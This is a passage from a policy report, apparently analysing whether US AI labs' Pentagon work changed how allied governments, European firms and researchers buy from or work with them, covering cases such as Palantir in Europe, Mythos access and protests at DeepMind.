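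Japan's response is more informative because Japan had a choice between American labs. It suggested it might turn to OpenAI to strengthen its cyber defenses, according to *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026). By then OpenAI was supplying the Pentagon's classified networks, and the Pentagon was phasing Anthropic out. A government worried about defense ties would have been unlikely to lean toward OpenAI. South Korea publicly emphasized self-reliance and was already running a state-backed competition to develop Korean-language models.

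### Palantir in Europe

European governments have gone furthest in replacing Palantir. Its software combines a customer's data with other companies' models, and it is not an AI lab itself. But it has closer ties to armed forces and intelligence agencies than any lab does, since it started with CIA support and built the Pentagon's Maven system. If defense work drives away foreign governments, Palantir should have lost some of their business.

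On June 16, French prime minister Sébastien Lecornu announced that the DGSI, France's domestic intelligence service, would replace Palantir with a French company, according to Euronews' *French security service to replace Palantir with domestic firm* (2026). The new supplier, ChapsVision, also has contracts across French ministries. The Star's *Palantir faces growing continental backlash* (2026) reports that security services in Germany and Poland are looking at domestic alternatives.

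European armies are also seeking alternatives to US suppliers, according to *European defense firms challenge Palantir as militaries seek US alternatives*, a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post in November 2026. Germany plans to deploy an AI system for combining military data next year, and Palantir is not on its shortlist. A person familiar with the process said that the candidates could not match Palantir but would be good enough, meeting about 80% of the army's needs within a year. They would also keep national data under German control. The Netherlands uses some Palantir software and wants a European replacement within two years. France is building its own system, Arcadia, with several suppliers, and hopes to have a field-ready version by mid-2027.

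Critics of Palantir object to its defense work. Desmarais (2026), in *Why are European governments reevaluating their agreements with US defence tech contractor*, mentions its links to militaries in current wars and to US immigration enforcement. But most of the customers now looking for other suppliers are armies and intelligence services, which are unlikely to object to military and intelligence work. The companies competing to replace Palantir also do this work, including Helsing, a German defense company that launched its own military intelligence software in November.

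The best clue to the motive is a dispute between Berlin and Paris over Arcadia, a French rival to Palantir. German officials worry that Arcadia would replace dependence on an American company with dependence on a French one, according to internal notes described in The Next Web's *Berlin fears France’s Palantir rival is a new dependency, Politico reports*. If Palantir's ties to the American military were the main problem, a French system would solve it, but the Germans seem to want a system that no other country controls.

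An army's fear of losing access is also understandable. Reuters notes that Ukraine had reported serious disruptions to its SpaceX satellite service along the entire front line the week before. Some of the distrust is political. Germany's defense minister, Boris Pistorius, was concerned that Peter Thiel, a Palantir co-founder close to Trump, owned part of the German drone maker Stark Defence. His ministry approved a contract with Stark after assurances that Thiel would have no control over it, Digital Today reported in April.

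The search for alternatives began before the export order. Digital Today reported Germany's exclusion of Palantir in April, and Desmarais wrote about the wider European review a week before the order. Concern about American technology in general is older still. The Irish Times' *Can Europe break free of American tech supremacy?* (2025) reported that the head of OVHcloud, a French cloud company, was meeting digital ministers from EU countries almost every week in July 2025. The Pentagon signed its contracts with the four labs that same month, long before anyone in Europe had reason to follow them closely.

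Leaving Palantir will take years, and some customers aren't trying to leave. NATO bought Palantir's Maven system because it saw no real competitor. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, has called European officials reckless for turning away from American technology (Oren, 2026, *Palantir’s clash with Europe exposes the limits of technological sovereignty*). Karp has a commercial interest in this argument, but the German shortlist suggests he is right that turning away means losing capability.

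### France bars ChatGPT from its ministries

France also made the clearest decision against a product from one of the four labs. On the day of the Palantir announcement, it began giving all its civil servants AI tools based on a French model and barred them from using ChatGPT and similar services. The aim was to protect sensitive data, according to *ChatGPT interdit aux fonctionnaires* (Imperatrice, 2026), which draws on an interview with the responsible minister, David Amiel.

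The announcement came four days after the export order, which is too little time to prepare software for a whole civil service, so the plan must already have existed. The order probably made it easier to defend. France also doesn't object to AI companies that work with armies. Mistral, the leading French developer, announced a partnership with Helsing in February 2025 to build AI for defense. A rule about sensitive data would exclude OpenAI even if the company had never signed a Pentagon contract.

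The plan also included industrial policy. *Franța face o nouă mutare în „războiul AI* (Jucan, 2026) reports that Lecornu announced another €655 million of investment in AI on the same day. That is less than 1% of the $125 billion that AI Frontiers says Meta alone would invest in 2026. Europe has under 5% of the world's AI infrastructure and the United States has 75%, according to the German economist Clemens Fuest, quoted by DW.

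Britain has announced a £500 million fund for sovereign AI, meaning AI that a state can control and keep running without another state's permission. Its science secretary, Liz Kendall, said the aim was "reducing over-dependencies". No British model competes with Fable or Mythos, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya in *Who pulls the plug?*, and the gap won't close quickly. The British government signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI in July 2025, within days of the Pentagon's contracts with the labs. It doesn't commit anyone to buy anything, but ministers would have waited longer to sign it if they had strongly objected to the labs' work for the Pentagon.

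Canada still depends heavily on American suppliers. Three US companies receive about 85% of the country's spending on cloud infrastructure, and three account for about 88% of the AI models its businesses use, according to RBC's *Sovereign AI* (2026).

European alternatives to US labs still involve American and Chinese companies. Microsoft is putting billions of dollars into Mistral's computing capacity in Europe, according to Hsiao's *Microsoft's multibillion-dollar Mistral deal gives regulated industries European alternative to US-controlled AI* (2026). Mistral's plans for European sovereignty also include language models from China, as ServerNews' *Концепция европейского ИИ-суверенитета Mistral AI включает создание 1 ГВт мощностей* (2026) reported in August. Chinese models can still fit those plans because once a company has downloaded an open-weight model (one whose developer publishes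 the files needed to run it), nobody in Washington or Beijing can switch it off.

### Comparing the reasons

The table lists the reasons that governments gave, or that reports attribute to them, alongside the most useful fact for judging whether defense work was the cause.

| Decision | Reason given | Evidence on defense work | Likeliest main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| France replaces Palantir at the DGSI | Too much reliance on the US | The buyer is itself an intelligence service | Fear of dependence |
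| Germany leaves Palantir off its army shortlist | Control of national data | Berlin distrusts a French system too | Control |
| The Netherlands looks for a European replacement | Less dependence on the US | The new suppliers will serve the army | Fear of dependence |
| France bars ChatGPT for civil servants | Protection of sensitive data | Mistral also does defense work | Data control and industrial policy |
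| Britain asks for an exemption from the export order | Access to the best models | Anthropic's work for US agencies was public | Need for the product |
| Japan considers OpenAI for cyber defense | Stronger cyber defense | OpenAI supplies classified US networks | Availability |

Officials may not always give their real reasons. A NATO member uncomfortable with a lab's part in the bombing of Iran has good diplomatic reasons to talk about "sovereignty" instead. Brazil may likewise have hidden its anger about American spying when it rejected Boeing in 2013.

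But if governments privately objected to defense work, their choice of companies would probably still reflect it. They would probably prefer Anthropic, which lost its Pentagon business by refusing demands, to OpenAI and Google, which kept theirs, and be wary of European companies that arm European forces. These six decisions show neither pattern, but six is a small sample, and most involve buyers with military or security needs of their own. A health or education ministry might be more sensitive to a lab's military ties. In London, protesters have urged the government to end Palantir's contract with the National Health Service.

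### India, Brazil and the Gulf

Governments outside the US alliance system have more reason to fear that a lab will side with Washington. Yet at the G7 summit, India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, called for "broad and inclusive" access to American models, DW reports. He was asking for more American AI, on terms that would prevent Washington from cutting off individual countries.

India is also paying for an alternative. In March 2024 its government approved about $1.25 billion for a national AI program that includes computing power and Indian models. Brazil announced a plan in July 2024 to spend 23 billion reais on AI over four years. Both decisions came about a year or more before the Pentagon's contracts with the four labs, so the contracts can't explain them. Development policy and the wish for models that work well in local languages are better explanations. Coverage of the export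 order has focused much less on Brazil than on India, so it is hard to say whether Brazil's government changed any plans in response.

The United Arab Emirates has tied itself more closely to an American lab. It hosts data centers that are part of OpenAI's international program, which Chatham House describes as building on "democratic AI rails", although the UAE is a monarchy. The country gets computing power and a close relationship with Washington, and OpenAI's defense work has not deterred it. It is also rich enough to develop its own models while working with OpenAI, and Neil Shah of the research company Counterpoint told Gordon that he expects Middle Eastern countries to build their own.

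### Have governments switched to Chinese models?

Chinese companies immediately tried to benefit from the export order. Knowledge Atlas, also known as z.ai, released a new open model and said that frontier intelligence should not be "subject to withdrawal". Its shares rose more than 30% the following Monday. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge said that governments and companies would "definitely" explore models from outside the United States, including Chinese ones.

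Chinese models were already popular by then, so the order may have helped their growth but did not start it. In the week before Gordon's article, the four most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, all came from Chinese companies. Duffy had reported earlier in the year that Chinese open-weight models had overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing such models.

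These figures cover developers and businesses, not governments. None of the governments discussed here is known to have replaced an American lab's model with a Chinese one because of the export order or the labs' defense work. Such a change could be hard to see from outside, because a ministry can download an open model without signing a contract or telling its developer.

Price is a simpler explanation for most of the demand. In June, DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost $3.48 per million tokens of output, while Fable 5 cost $50. A token is roughly a short word or part of one. DeepSeek estimated that it was three to six months behind the best models, a gap that matters little for many office tasks. A ministry in Nairobi that chooses DeepSeek because it costs about a fourteenth as much would probably make the same choice if Anthropic had never worked for the Pentagon.

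## Why do some allied governments welcome the labs' defense work?

OpenAI was pursuing a NATO contract in March 2026, while Americans were still deleting ChatGPT over the company's deal with the Pentagon. Techzine's *After Pentagon deal, OpenAI sets its sights on NATO* noted that public-sector customers would provide much steadier business than the subscribers who had left for Claude. *NATO's AI cyber defense work hits up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens* (Zorz, 2026) reports OpenAI's announcement in November that NATO had used up to 300 billion tokens a month of its models for cyber defense. That is roughly as much text as two million books, though much of it is probably code that an AI agent rereads at each step.

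Allied officials rarely set out the whole case for welcoming the labs' defense work, but put together it has four premises:

- Allies depend on American military strength, so better tools for US forces protect them too.
- Allied forces operate together, so their systems have to be compatible.
- A model that runs on classified US networks has met strict security demands.
- A lab that refuses a request from the US military might refuse the same request from an ally.

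If these are all true, a Pentagon contract should make an allied government trust a lab more. NATO chose OpenAI, so the company's Pentagon contract did not deter it. But purchases can't prove that any government reasons this way, since NATO could have chosen OpenAI despite the contract.

### What allies have bought

| Customer | US supplier | What it gets |
|---|---|---|
| NATO-Ukraine analysis and training center | Google | Classified cloud with AI |
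| NATO's core institutions | OpenAI | Cybersecurity models |
| Ukraine's digital ministry | OpenAI | Cybersecurity models for civilian infrastructure |
| National agencies in France, Germany and Poland | OpenAI | Cybersecurity models |
| British government | Anthropic | Early access to Mythos |
| Australian security agencies | Anthropic | Access to Mythos from June 2026, soon interrupted |

NATO's Communications and Information Agency (NCIA) awarded Google the contract in November 2025. Defence Online (2025) put its value at several million dollars. The center that will use it studies the lessons of the war with Russia. The center is also supposed to lead NATO's move to AI and secure cloud computing, according to Breaking Defense's *Joint Ukraine-NATO training and analysis team gets classified, AI-enabled Google Cloud* (2025). The contract could therefore influence larger purchases later.

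OpenAI supplies its allied customers through Daybreak, a program for vetted cyber defenders. Poland's cyber response team used the models to help find six vulnerabilities in the software that runs MikroTik's network equipment, and MikroTik has fixed them. Most public information about this work comes from OpenAI's own announcement, *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*. EconoTimes' *OpenAI says NATO uses AI tools to help defend allied networks* (2026) points out that OpenAI did not specify the period NATO's usage figure covers.

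Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview to only two governments, the American and the British, and to about 50 mostly American companies and organizations. On June 2, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries would join its cyber defense program. The company had discussed the expansion with the US government for several weeks. The *Financial Times* reported that the new countries included France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Belgium, Sweden, Switzerland, India, Japan and South Korea, and that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, would also get access.

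A spokesperson for the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence agency, also welcomed the news, according to Information Age's *Anthropic gives Mythos AI to Australia's cyber defenders*. The directorate works closely with the NSA, so it was unlikely to object to a lab doing the same.

### Does American strength protect allies?

Estonia has about 1.3 million people and a border with Russia. Its cyber ambassador, Helen Popp, told Politico before NATO's July summit that "AI is fundamentally changing the threat landscape, and NATO needs to adapt accordingly." She argued that allies can have every capability their adversaries have if they move first (Stanciuc, 2026, *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit*). Estonia can't build a model like Mythos itself, so in practice it would have to use someone else's to move first.

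Popp's argument supports stronger allied defenses, but those defenses don't have to be American. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, also argues that Europe's adversaries already use AI, and concludes that Europe needs its own AI, as RTÉ's *Mistral defends military AI, expands data centres* (2026) reported.

Better American tools protect allies only if the United States uses them on the allies' behalf. NATO played no active role in the Iran war, and in June President Trump criticized its members for being reluctant to get involved. "I just want loyalty," he said, according to PBS's *What to know about NATO's summit in Turkey*. Shortly before the summit, the Pentagon surprised allies with a six-month review of the American military presence in Europe.

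At the summit, European leaders faced an American government still focused on Iran and Greenland, according to the law firm Steptoe in *NATO's 2026 Ankara summit projects conflict rather than unity*. Greenland belongs to Denmark, a NATO member, and Trump wants it for the United States. A Danish official could therefore see a better-equipped American military as both protection and a threat. American tariffs on allies are a milder example of the same problem.

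Jens Stoltenberg, who led NATO when Trump nearly upended its 2018 summit, has written that if a president disowned the other allies and walked out, NATO's security guarantee would not be "worth very much" (quoted in Cook, *NATO chief faces challenge at summit as Trump demands loyalty*).

The premise that allies benefit from the labs' defense work is strongest for cyber defense. MikroTik's routers will stay repaired whatever the US government does next. Faster targeting in Iran does little for Estonia unless the same forces would defend Estonia.

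### Do joint operations need American models?

Allied forces need compatible systems. NCIA is buying a new air command platform that will let NATO and its members exchange operational information securely. It has given trial contracts to two American companies, Anduril and Palantir, and a French company, Athea, and will choose one of the three, according to NCIA's *NATO accelerates transformation of air command and control with key contract awards*.

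Some of the closest cooperation is among the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. All five have signed an agreement on Project Overmatch, the US Navy's effort to connect its forces digitally. The agreement lets allies place experts on the American project team, according to NAVWAR, the Navy's information warfare command.

Japan has also committed to a sovereign cloud. *Japan's Sovereign Cloud Commitment at the U.S.-Japan Summit*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, places this among several allied projects designed to work with American defense and intelligence networks. The most advanced is Australia's, which is worth at least $1.44 billion. Analysts such as Corben want Australia, Japan and the United States to share more defense intelligence. His paper for the United States Studies Centre in Sydney, *AJUSINT*, argues that joint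 work on space-based collection would also help Australia and Japan develop their own capabilities.

Allies can do all of this with different AI models. Two armies can exchange data if they agree on formats and secure connections, and NATO designed its air platform around open standards that a French supplier can meet. The Pentagon kept Maven when it replaced Claude with ChatGPT and Grok in that system. Compatibility is therefore a good reason to buy an American command system but a weak one to choose OpenAI's model over Mistral's. The two purchases may still be hard to separate, because an army that already runs Google's classified cloud will probably find Gemini the easiest model to add.

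### What a Pentagon contract says about security

*Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026) reports that on May 1, 2026, the Pentagon signed agreements with seven companies to put their AI on its classified networks. The companies included OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which owns xAI. A small country's defense ministry can't examine these products as thoroughly as the Pentagon can, so it might reasonably treat the agreements as a sign of quality.

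But the Pentagon left Anthropic off its list of suppliers because of their dispute over restrictions, even though Claude had already been used for classified work. The list therefore reflects which companies accepted the Pentagon's terms, as well as whose products are secure.

American checks also focus on whether an enemy could get into the system. Beyond that, an ally worries that the US government could read its data or switch the system off, and the Pentagon has no reason to test for either.

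NATO does its own testing. The three bidders for the air command platform must install their systems in NATO's environments, where NCIA will try them in realistic missions. NCIA still seems to be comparing suppliers. Its general manager, Dylan Browne, said that experience with OpenAI's models would help the agency "evaluate competing solutions and make informed procurement decisions."

### Would a lab that refused the Pentagon refuse an ally?

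The Pentagon's Emil Michael said in September that the department needs to use software "for all lawful purposes, in an unconstrained way" (Constantin, 2026, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*). An allied general might well agree, because a supplier that can veto an operation is a risk to any army.

Arthur Mensch, chief executive of Mistral, which sells to armies, has made one of the clearest arguments in Europe for letting governments decide how they use AI. "Choices about deployment and usage are not our business," he told AFP in May. He argued that a defense ministry has far more legitimacy to make such decisions than a technology supplier, and called people who disagree "ideologues", according to AFP's *Mistral says would not interfere if its AI is used* (2026). He accepted that Mistral is responsible for choosing its customers.

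Anthropic's refusals do not seem to have deterred allied governments, which badly wanted Mythos only a few months after the company defied the Pentagon. Neither of Anthropic's red lines restricts software repair. A ministry that wanted an AI model to control drones without human involvement would have more reason to worry about such refusals.

Allies lost access to Mythos because Anthropic obeyed the American export order of June 12, which came ten days after the company announced the expansion of Glasswing. ENISA had received an invitation but then learned that access was no longer possible, according to Techzine's *Small group of users retains access to Mythos*. In July, Information Age was still asking when Anthropic's Australian partners might get Mythos back.

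More than 100 senior American and allied cyber experts signed an open letter within a week of the order, asking the US government to lift it. German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* reports that leading voices called the order a self-inflicted setback that had pushed allies away. The government lifted the order. Chatham House expected many allies to applaud, but described American policy as volatile. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department can withdraw access again.

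Allies are more likely to lose a model because Washington tells the lab to stop than because the lab disapproves of their plans, so the fourth premise leads them to worry about the less likely cause.

ENISA found another supplier in OpenAI, and by November it had used the company's models to identify four vulnerabilities in software used across EU institutions. All four now have fixes. ENISA also reviewed 27 software projects with CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the EU institutions, using several companies' models. The software's maintainers assessed 88 possible problems from that review and confirmed 95% of them. Competition between American labs gives allies some protection if one model becomes unavailable, but not if Washington restricts all of them.

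### Defense ministries don't speak for everyone

A defense ministry's approval of a product is weak evidence that it is acceptable for civilian use. Constantin notes that the EU's AI Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. If the German army chose an American model for such a purpose, nobody would have to check it against the act. Because of the same exemption, a European lab that refused a military request could rely only on its contract.

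Techzine expected national governments to be harder for OpenAI to win over than NATO. The governments would need compromises on data protection, on running the models on European servers and on how they could later leave OpenAI.

France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, has access to OpenAI's models through Daybreak, while the government has barred ordinary civil servants from using ChatGPT. These policies are consistent if the main concern is keeping control of data. ANSSI's specialists can decide which code to show the model and check what it finds, whereas a tax official who pastes a citizen's file into ChatGPT discloses information that the government cannot take back.

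Voters may also disagree with their defense ministry. The nine-country survey described earlier suggests that if a German defense official buys an American model, voters may accept its use for defense but dislike the supplier.

### Has defense work hurt Mistral or Helsing?

European AI companies that work for armies are a useful comparison because they share the military purpose without the American ties. Mistral signed a memorandum of understanding with the French defense ministry's AI agency in March 2025, according to the Ministère des Armées. Army Recognition reported in *France deploys Mistral AI across military to accelerate operational decision making* that a three-year framework deal followed in December. Mistral (2026) advertises its research for the ministry, including work on robotics, on its website.

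AFP reports that Mistral gets between 10% and 15% of its revenue from defense and has contracts with the French, Singaporean and Luxembourg armed forces. The company is targeting €1 billion of revenue for the end of 2026, according to French Tech Journal's *Mistral AI CEO Mensch to French lawmakers*. The same share of that revenue would be €100 million to €150 million a year. Defense is almost certainly a larger share of Mistral's business than the Pentagon is of OpenAI's or Anthropic's.

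Mistral's work goes beyond office software. Companies could build its smaller models into drones and other weapons, according to AFP. In June, Intelligence Online's *Mistral AI avance ses pions à Kiev pour bâtir une alternative européenne* (2026) reported that Mistral would send a team to Kyiv, with French official support, to work with Ukraine's defense innovation center. The company wanted access to combat data from Delta, Ukraine's battlefield information system.

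In May, Pope Leo XIV called in an encyclical for the world to "disarm AI", and three days later Mistral's Arthur Mensch answered that Europe could not risk holding back alone, according to The Next Web's *Mistral’s Arthur Mensch directly rebuts Pope Leo on AI in warfare*.

Civilian public bodies have kept working with Mistral anyway. French ministries arranged a joint trial of its Medium model in 2025, according to the Ministère de l'économie's *Convention de délégation de gestion* (2025). Belfiore's *ESA et Mistral unissent leurs forces pour accélérer l'IA en Europe* (2026) reports that the European Space Agency signed a letter of intent with the company in September 2026 on space engineering and Earth observation. The two also want to run the technology on European infrastructure.

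These customers have political and industrial reasons to support Mistral as a European company, so their loyalty is only moderate evidence of trust. A survey of Mistral's ordinary users would be better evidence. Mistral also sells mainly to businesses and governments, which makes it a less obvious target for a consumer boycott than ChatGPT.

Helsing, the German defense company, has no ordinary consumers, but its funding led to a protest against Spotify, which does. In 2025 the investment company of Daniel Ek, then Spotify's chief executive, led a funding round for Helsing. Musicians including Deerhoof, Xiu Xiu and King Gizzard & the Lizard Wizard then began removing their songs from Spotify (Michigan Public, 2025). EBU Spotlight's *Behind the Spotify boycott* found that part of the anger rested on a false connection between Helsing's technology and the war in Gaza. The artists also objected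 to money from music funding weapons.

The Spotify case suggests that moral objections hurt most when a familiar consumer brand is involved. It is weaker evidence about trust in Helsing at home, because most of the musical acts Michigan Public names are American, and Spotify had nearly 700 million users.

European governments do object when another country controls the technology, even if that country is also European. La Lettre's *How France's military AI programme came unstuck in Brussels* (2026) reports that France failed to get EU funding for Arcadia, its military command system involving Mistral, because the project was too French. Mistral's CEO, Arthur Mensch, told a French parliamentary inquiry that Anthropic's Mythos should not scan the French army's code because this would create a dependency almost impossible to reverse. He had a competing product in development, but his objection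 was about control. He also told the inquiry that American investors own less than 30% of Mistral, according to The Decoder's *Mistral CEO Arthur Mensch warns France against letting Anthropic's Mythos scan military*.

These cases suggest that European governments object more to foreign control than to military use. The comparison is inexact, because Mistral has not faced accusations like those about Claude's role in the bombing of Iran. A similar report about a French operation would be a harder test of French trust in Mistral.

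### How allied approval looks from outside

A government outside the alliance could take NATO's approval as a warning. In its November statement, OpenAI praises NATO's mission and describes its own help with Crossed Swords, an exercise in which participants built AI agents for "cyber operations". That term can include attacks. Stanciuc reports that US agencies have tested Mythos for digital espionage as well as defense. Officials in a country that NATO members spy on have good reason not to find this reassuring, even if officials in Warsaw do.

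Some countries outside the alliance apparently want access too. India and Switzerland have no defense treaty with the United States, yet both reportedly have participants in Glasswing. If so, neither Anthropic's work for American agencies nor NATO's place in the program deterred them.

Reports about Glasswing name no participating country in Africa or Latin America, although Anthropic has not published the full list and plans to extend the program much further. Governments in those regions use many of the same browsers and operating systems. They benefit when Glasswing's partners fix a flaw, but they depend on organizations in richer countries, including intelligence agencies, to find and disclose it.

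## Do researchers outside the United States avoid working with the labs?

In February 2018 the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST), a leading university, opened a center for military AI with the arms maker Hanwha Systems. Korean media reported that the center would develop autonomous weapons. Foreign scientists threatened to stop working with KAIST over its defense work, and the university met their main demand within hours.

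Toby Walsh, an AI professor in Sydney, had been asking KAIST about the center since early March, according to Times Higher Education's *Korean university warned of boycott over ‘killer robot’ fears*. When KAIST gave no assurances, he organized a boycott. In *Open Letter to Professor Sung-Chul Shin, President of KAIST*, Walsh, Williams and colleagues (2018) said they would not visit KAIST, host its visitors or contribute to any research project involving it until its president promised that the center would not develop autonomous weapons "lacking meaningful human control". The letter lists 57 names from 30 countries, although news reports counted 56. Only four signatories worked at American universities.

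The letter was due out on April 4. KAIST replied within hours that it had no plans to develop such weapons, according to TRT World's *AI researchers end ban after S Korean university says no*. By April 9 the researchers had called off the boycott, according to Times Higher Education's *Korean university ‘killer robots’ boycott called off* (2018).

KAIST did not have to give up military research. According to Taipei Times (2018), it said the center would work on command and control, navigation for large uncrewed submarines, aircraft training, and recognizing and tracking objects. Walsh himself thought AI had legitimate military uses, such as clearing minefields.

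The boycotters objected to one kind of weapon, and a promise not to build it satisfied them. Anthropic's and OpenAI's limits on autonomous weapons are similar promises. But KAIST could control what its own center built, whereas a lab usually can't see what the military does with its model on a classified network, so a researcher who accepted KAIST's promise might reasonably want more than a promise from a lab.

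### Why a company is harder to boycott

Discover's *Boycott Threat Terminated 'Killer Robot' Project* says the threat succeeded because it targeted a single university, KAIST, and used future collaboration as leverage. KAIST had 60 professors working on AI, who needed foreign colleagues to visit, host them and write papers with them. It also had little to lose by giving in, because it denied ever having planned the weapons.

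An AI lab needs outside academics much less than those academics need its models. A biologist in Melbourne who stops using Claude loses a useful tool, while Anthropic loses one customer. A lab also can't settle a dispute with academics by sending them a letter, because the promise they want may conflict with a Pentagon contract it has already signed.

Academics did criticize Google in 2018, when it was analyzing drone footage for the Pentagon in Project Maven. In an open letter reported by Fortune (2018), researchers warned of "a dangerous alliance" between companies that held personal data from around the world and "one country's military". Foreign users have a very similar fear about AI labs now. But Google gave up Maven after thousands of its own employees signed a petition and several resigned. Only staff can threaten a company with the loss of colleagues, as academics can threaten a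 university.

### Can university rules stop a project?

Some universities have rules that could limit defense ties even if no one protests. About 70 universities in Germany have a civil clause, a voluntary commitment to do research and teaching only for civilian or peaceful purposes, according to PRIF, a peace research institute in Frankfurt. Science Business puts the number at 76. *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses* (2025) argues that opening civilian institutions to military research threatens international scientific cooperation. It also mentions older examples outside Germany. The founding convention of CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, excludes work for military requirements, and the Science Council of Japan vowed in 1950 never to do research for war.

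It is unknown whether a civil clause has ever stopped a project with an AI lab. Most clauses probably wouldn't rule one out, because they restrict the purpose of a university's own research, not who else its suppliers sell to. A German chemist who uses Gemini to design a battery is doing civilian research, regardless of what Google sells to the Pentagon. A joint project with Google on recognizing objects in satellite images would be harder to justify under a civil clause, because Google could use the results in a product for armed forces.

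PRIF notes that civil clauses generally allow some cooperation with the German military or defense companies. The Technical University of Darmstadt says its research must have peaceful goals, but it accepts cooperation with the German military because it regards the military as a defensive force. A university that reasons this way might still object to helping the American military after the bombing of Iran.

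Civil clauses are also getting weaker. Bavaria effectively outlawed them in July 2024, according to Taipei Times (2025). A court that considered a ban on civil clauses reasoned that the ban protects the freedom of individual scientists, though the state can't force a university to work with the military, according to *Civil Clause* (2026), a page by AStA, Paderborn's student union. Paderborn's own senate was due to vote in July 2026 on replacing a binding promise with a looser one. The University of Kassel's senate has already weakened its clause, to the dismay of the education union GEW.

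Two Flemish universities, KU Leuven and VUB, have also loosened their limits on military research. Belga's *Flemish universities loosen restrictions on military research* reports that projects funded by domestic governments are more likely than others to win approval. Governments and possible new EU defense money are behind some of these changes, so the changes don't prove that academics have become more comfortable with military work. But they make European universities less likely to turn down an AI lab just because it has a military customer.

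### Protests at Google DeepMind in London

Google DeepMind is based in London, so it employs many foreign scientists who could object to working for the American military. Some objected before the labs signed their current Pentagon contracts. In May 2024, 200 employees, about 5% of the division, signed a letter asking the company to drop its military contracts, according to GZERO Media's *Deep conflict at DeepMind*.

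The protests grew in April 2026, when Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* reports that more than 600 employees from several parts of Google, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, signed a letter against classified work. They warned of "irreparable damage to Google's reputation, business, and role in the world."

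These employees predicted a loss of trust, and they know the company better than most outsiders. But they were also trying to stop the deal, and Gemini has gained hundreds of millions of users this year. The signatories were well under 1% of Google's workforce, and it is unclear how many of them worked outside the United States.

In May, DeepMind staff in Britain began trying to form a union. They wanted Google to stop supplying the American and Israeli militaries, restore its old pledge on weapons and surveillance, create an independent ethics body, and let individuals refuse projects on moral grounds. *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that 98% backed the bid in a vote, but only existing members of the Communication Workers Union took part, so the vote showed narrower support than the headline suggests.

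Google declined to recognize the unions voluntarily and offered talks through Acas, a public mediation body, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). The talks did not satisfy the staff. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026) reports that on November 12 the unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, a British government body, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot. A ballot of the 1,000 or so eligible staff would be much better evidence than an open letter, because it would also count those who disagree.

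A union ballot at DeepMind would be hard to interpret as a judgment on the Pentagon. Steinhorn (2026) interviewed two organizers for *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* and reports that much of the impetus for the union drive came from anger about the Israeli military's use of DeepMind's technology in Gaza. One member told her they had joined because AI helps authoritarian governments in general, and counted the American government among them. A ballot also covers more than military contracts. When Google refused to recognize the union, it described the request as one to bargain over pay, hours and holiday.

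### Three researchers who left

Resignations are rarer than signatures, but people who resign give up more. At least three researchers with European ties left Google in 2026 over its military contracts.

| Researcher | Work at Google | Objection to defense work | Other reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|
| René Mayrhofer | Android security, alongside a professorship in Austria | The Pentagon might use Google's AI against Europeans | Google's retreat from its climate goals |
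| Sofia Liguori | Research engineer at DeepMind in London | Contracts with the US and Israel | The race to deploy AI agents |
| Andreas Kirsch | AI researcher at DeepMind | Google cannot control or veto the Pentagon's uses | Weak oversight of future superintelligence |

Liguori, an Italian, joined DeepMind in 2023 to work on routing power through electricity grids. The day after Google announced its classified contract with the Pentagon, she stopped working, using sick leave and holiday, and in October she resigned. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that her doubts began earlier, when she learned about Project Nimbus, Google's cloud contract with Israel. The Pentagon contract seems to have prompted her decision to leave.

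*我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of a BBC report, gives Kirsch's reasons. He thought Google's oversight was too weak both for military and classified uses and for developing superintelligence safely.

Mayrhofer is the clearest example of a foreign scientist who stopped working with a lab's parent company because he feared for people in his own part of the world. He is a tenured professor of computer security in Linz and had worked on Android's security since 2017. Business Insider's *A Google Director Quit Over the Company's Pentagon AI Deal* (2026) quotes a message in which he wrote that the Pentagon would probably use Google's products "directly against me and mine". He also worried about mass surveillance of EU citizens. According to TechSpot, he calls himself a pacifist who would not work for a military engaged in offensive warfare.

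When Mayrhofer joined Google, Donald Trump was already president and American surveillance law already applied to the company. In *Why I'm Forced to Say Farewell* (Mayrhofer, 2026), he recalls having qualms about Trump but admiring Google for dropping a Pentagon contract when its staff objected. He left after it signed a new one. Trump's second term has alarmed him more than the first, so defense work was not the only thing that changed, but he names defense work as the reason he had to resign.

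Mayrhofer said leaving was easier for him because he did not depend on his Google salary. Colleagues with the same objections may have stayed because they could not afford to leave.

Researchers may also be unable to speak out. Liguori told the BBC that, in principle, she is not allowed to criticize Google for the rest of her life, and that people there fear retaliation. Google said it has safe channels for raising concerns and strict rules against retaliation. But *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that staff have protested against a lifelong ban on disparaging the company. Google says it will ease the terms for new hires. Such a ban could keep some resignations over defense work hidden.

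A former DeepMind researcher who objected to Google's contracts with the US Department of Homeland Security thought the company would not care if 100 ordinary engineers quit, but might care if ten stars did, because AI research depends on a few people who are hard to replace (*Why I left Google DeepMind*). None of the three resignations in the table has made Google cancel a contract.

### What do outside academics do?

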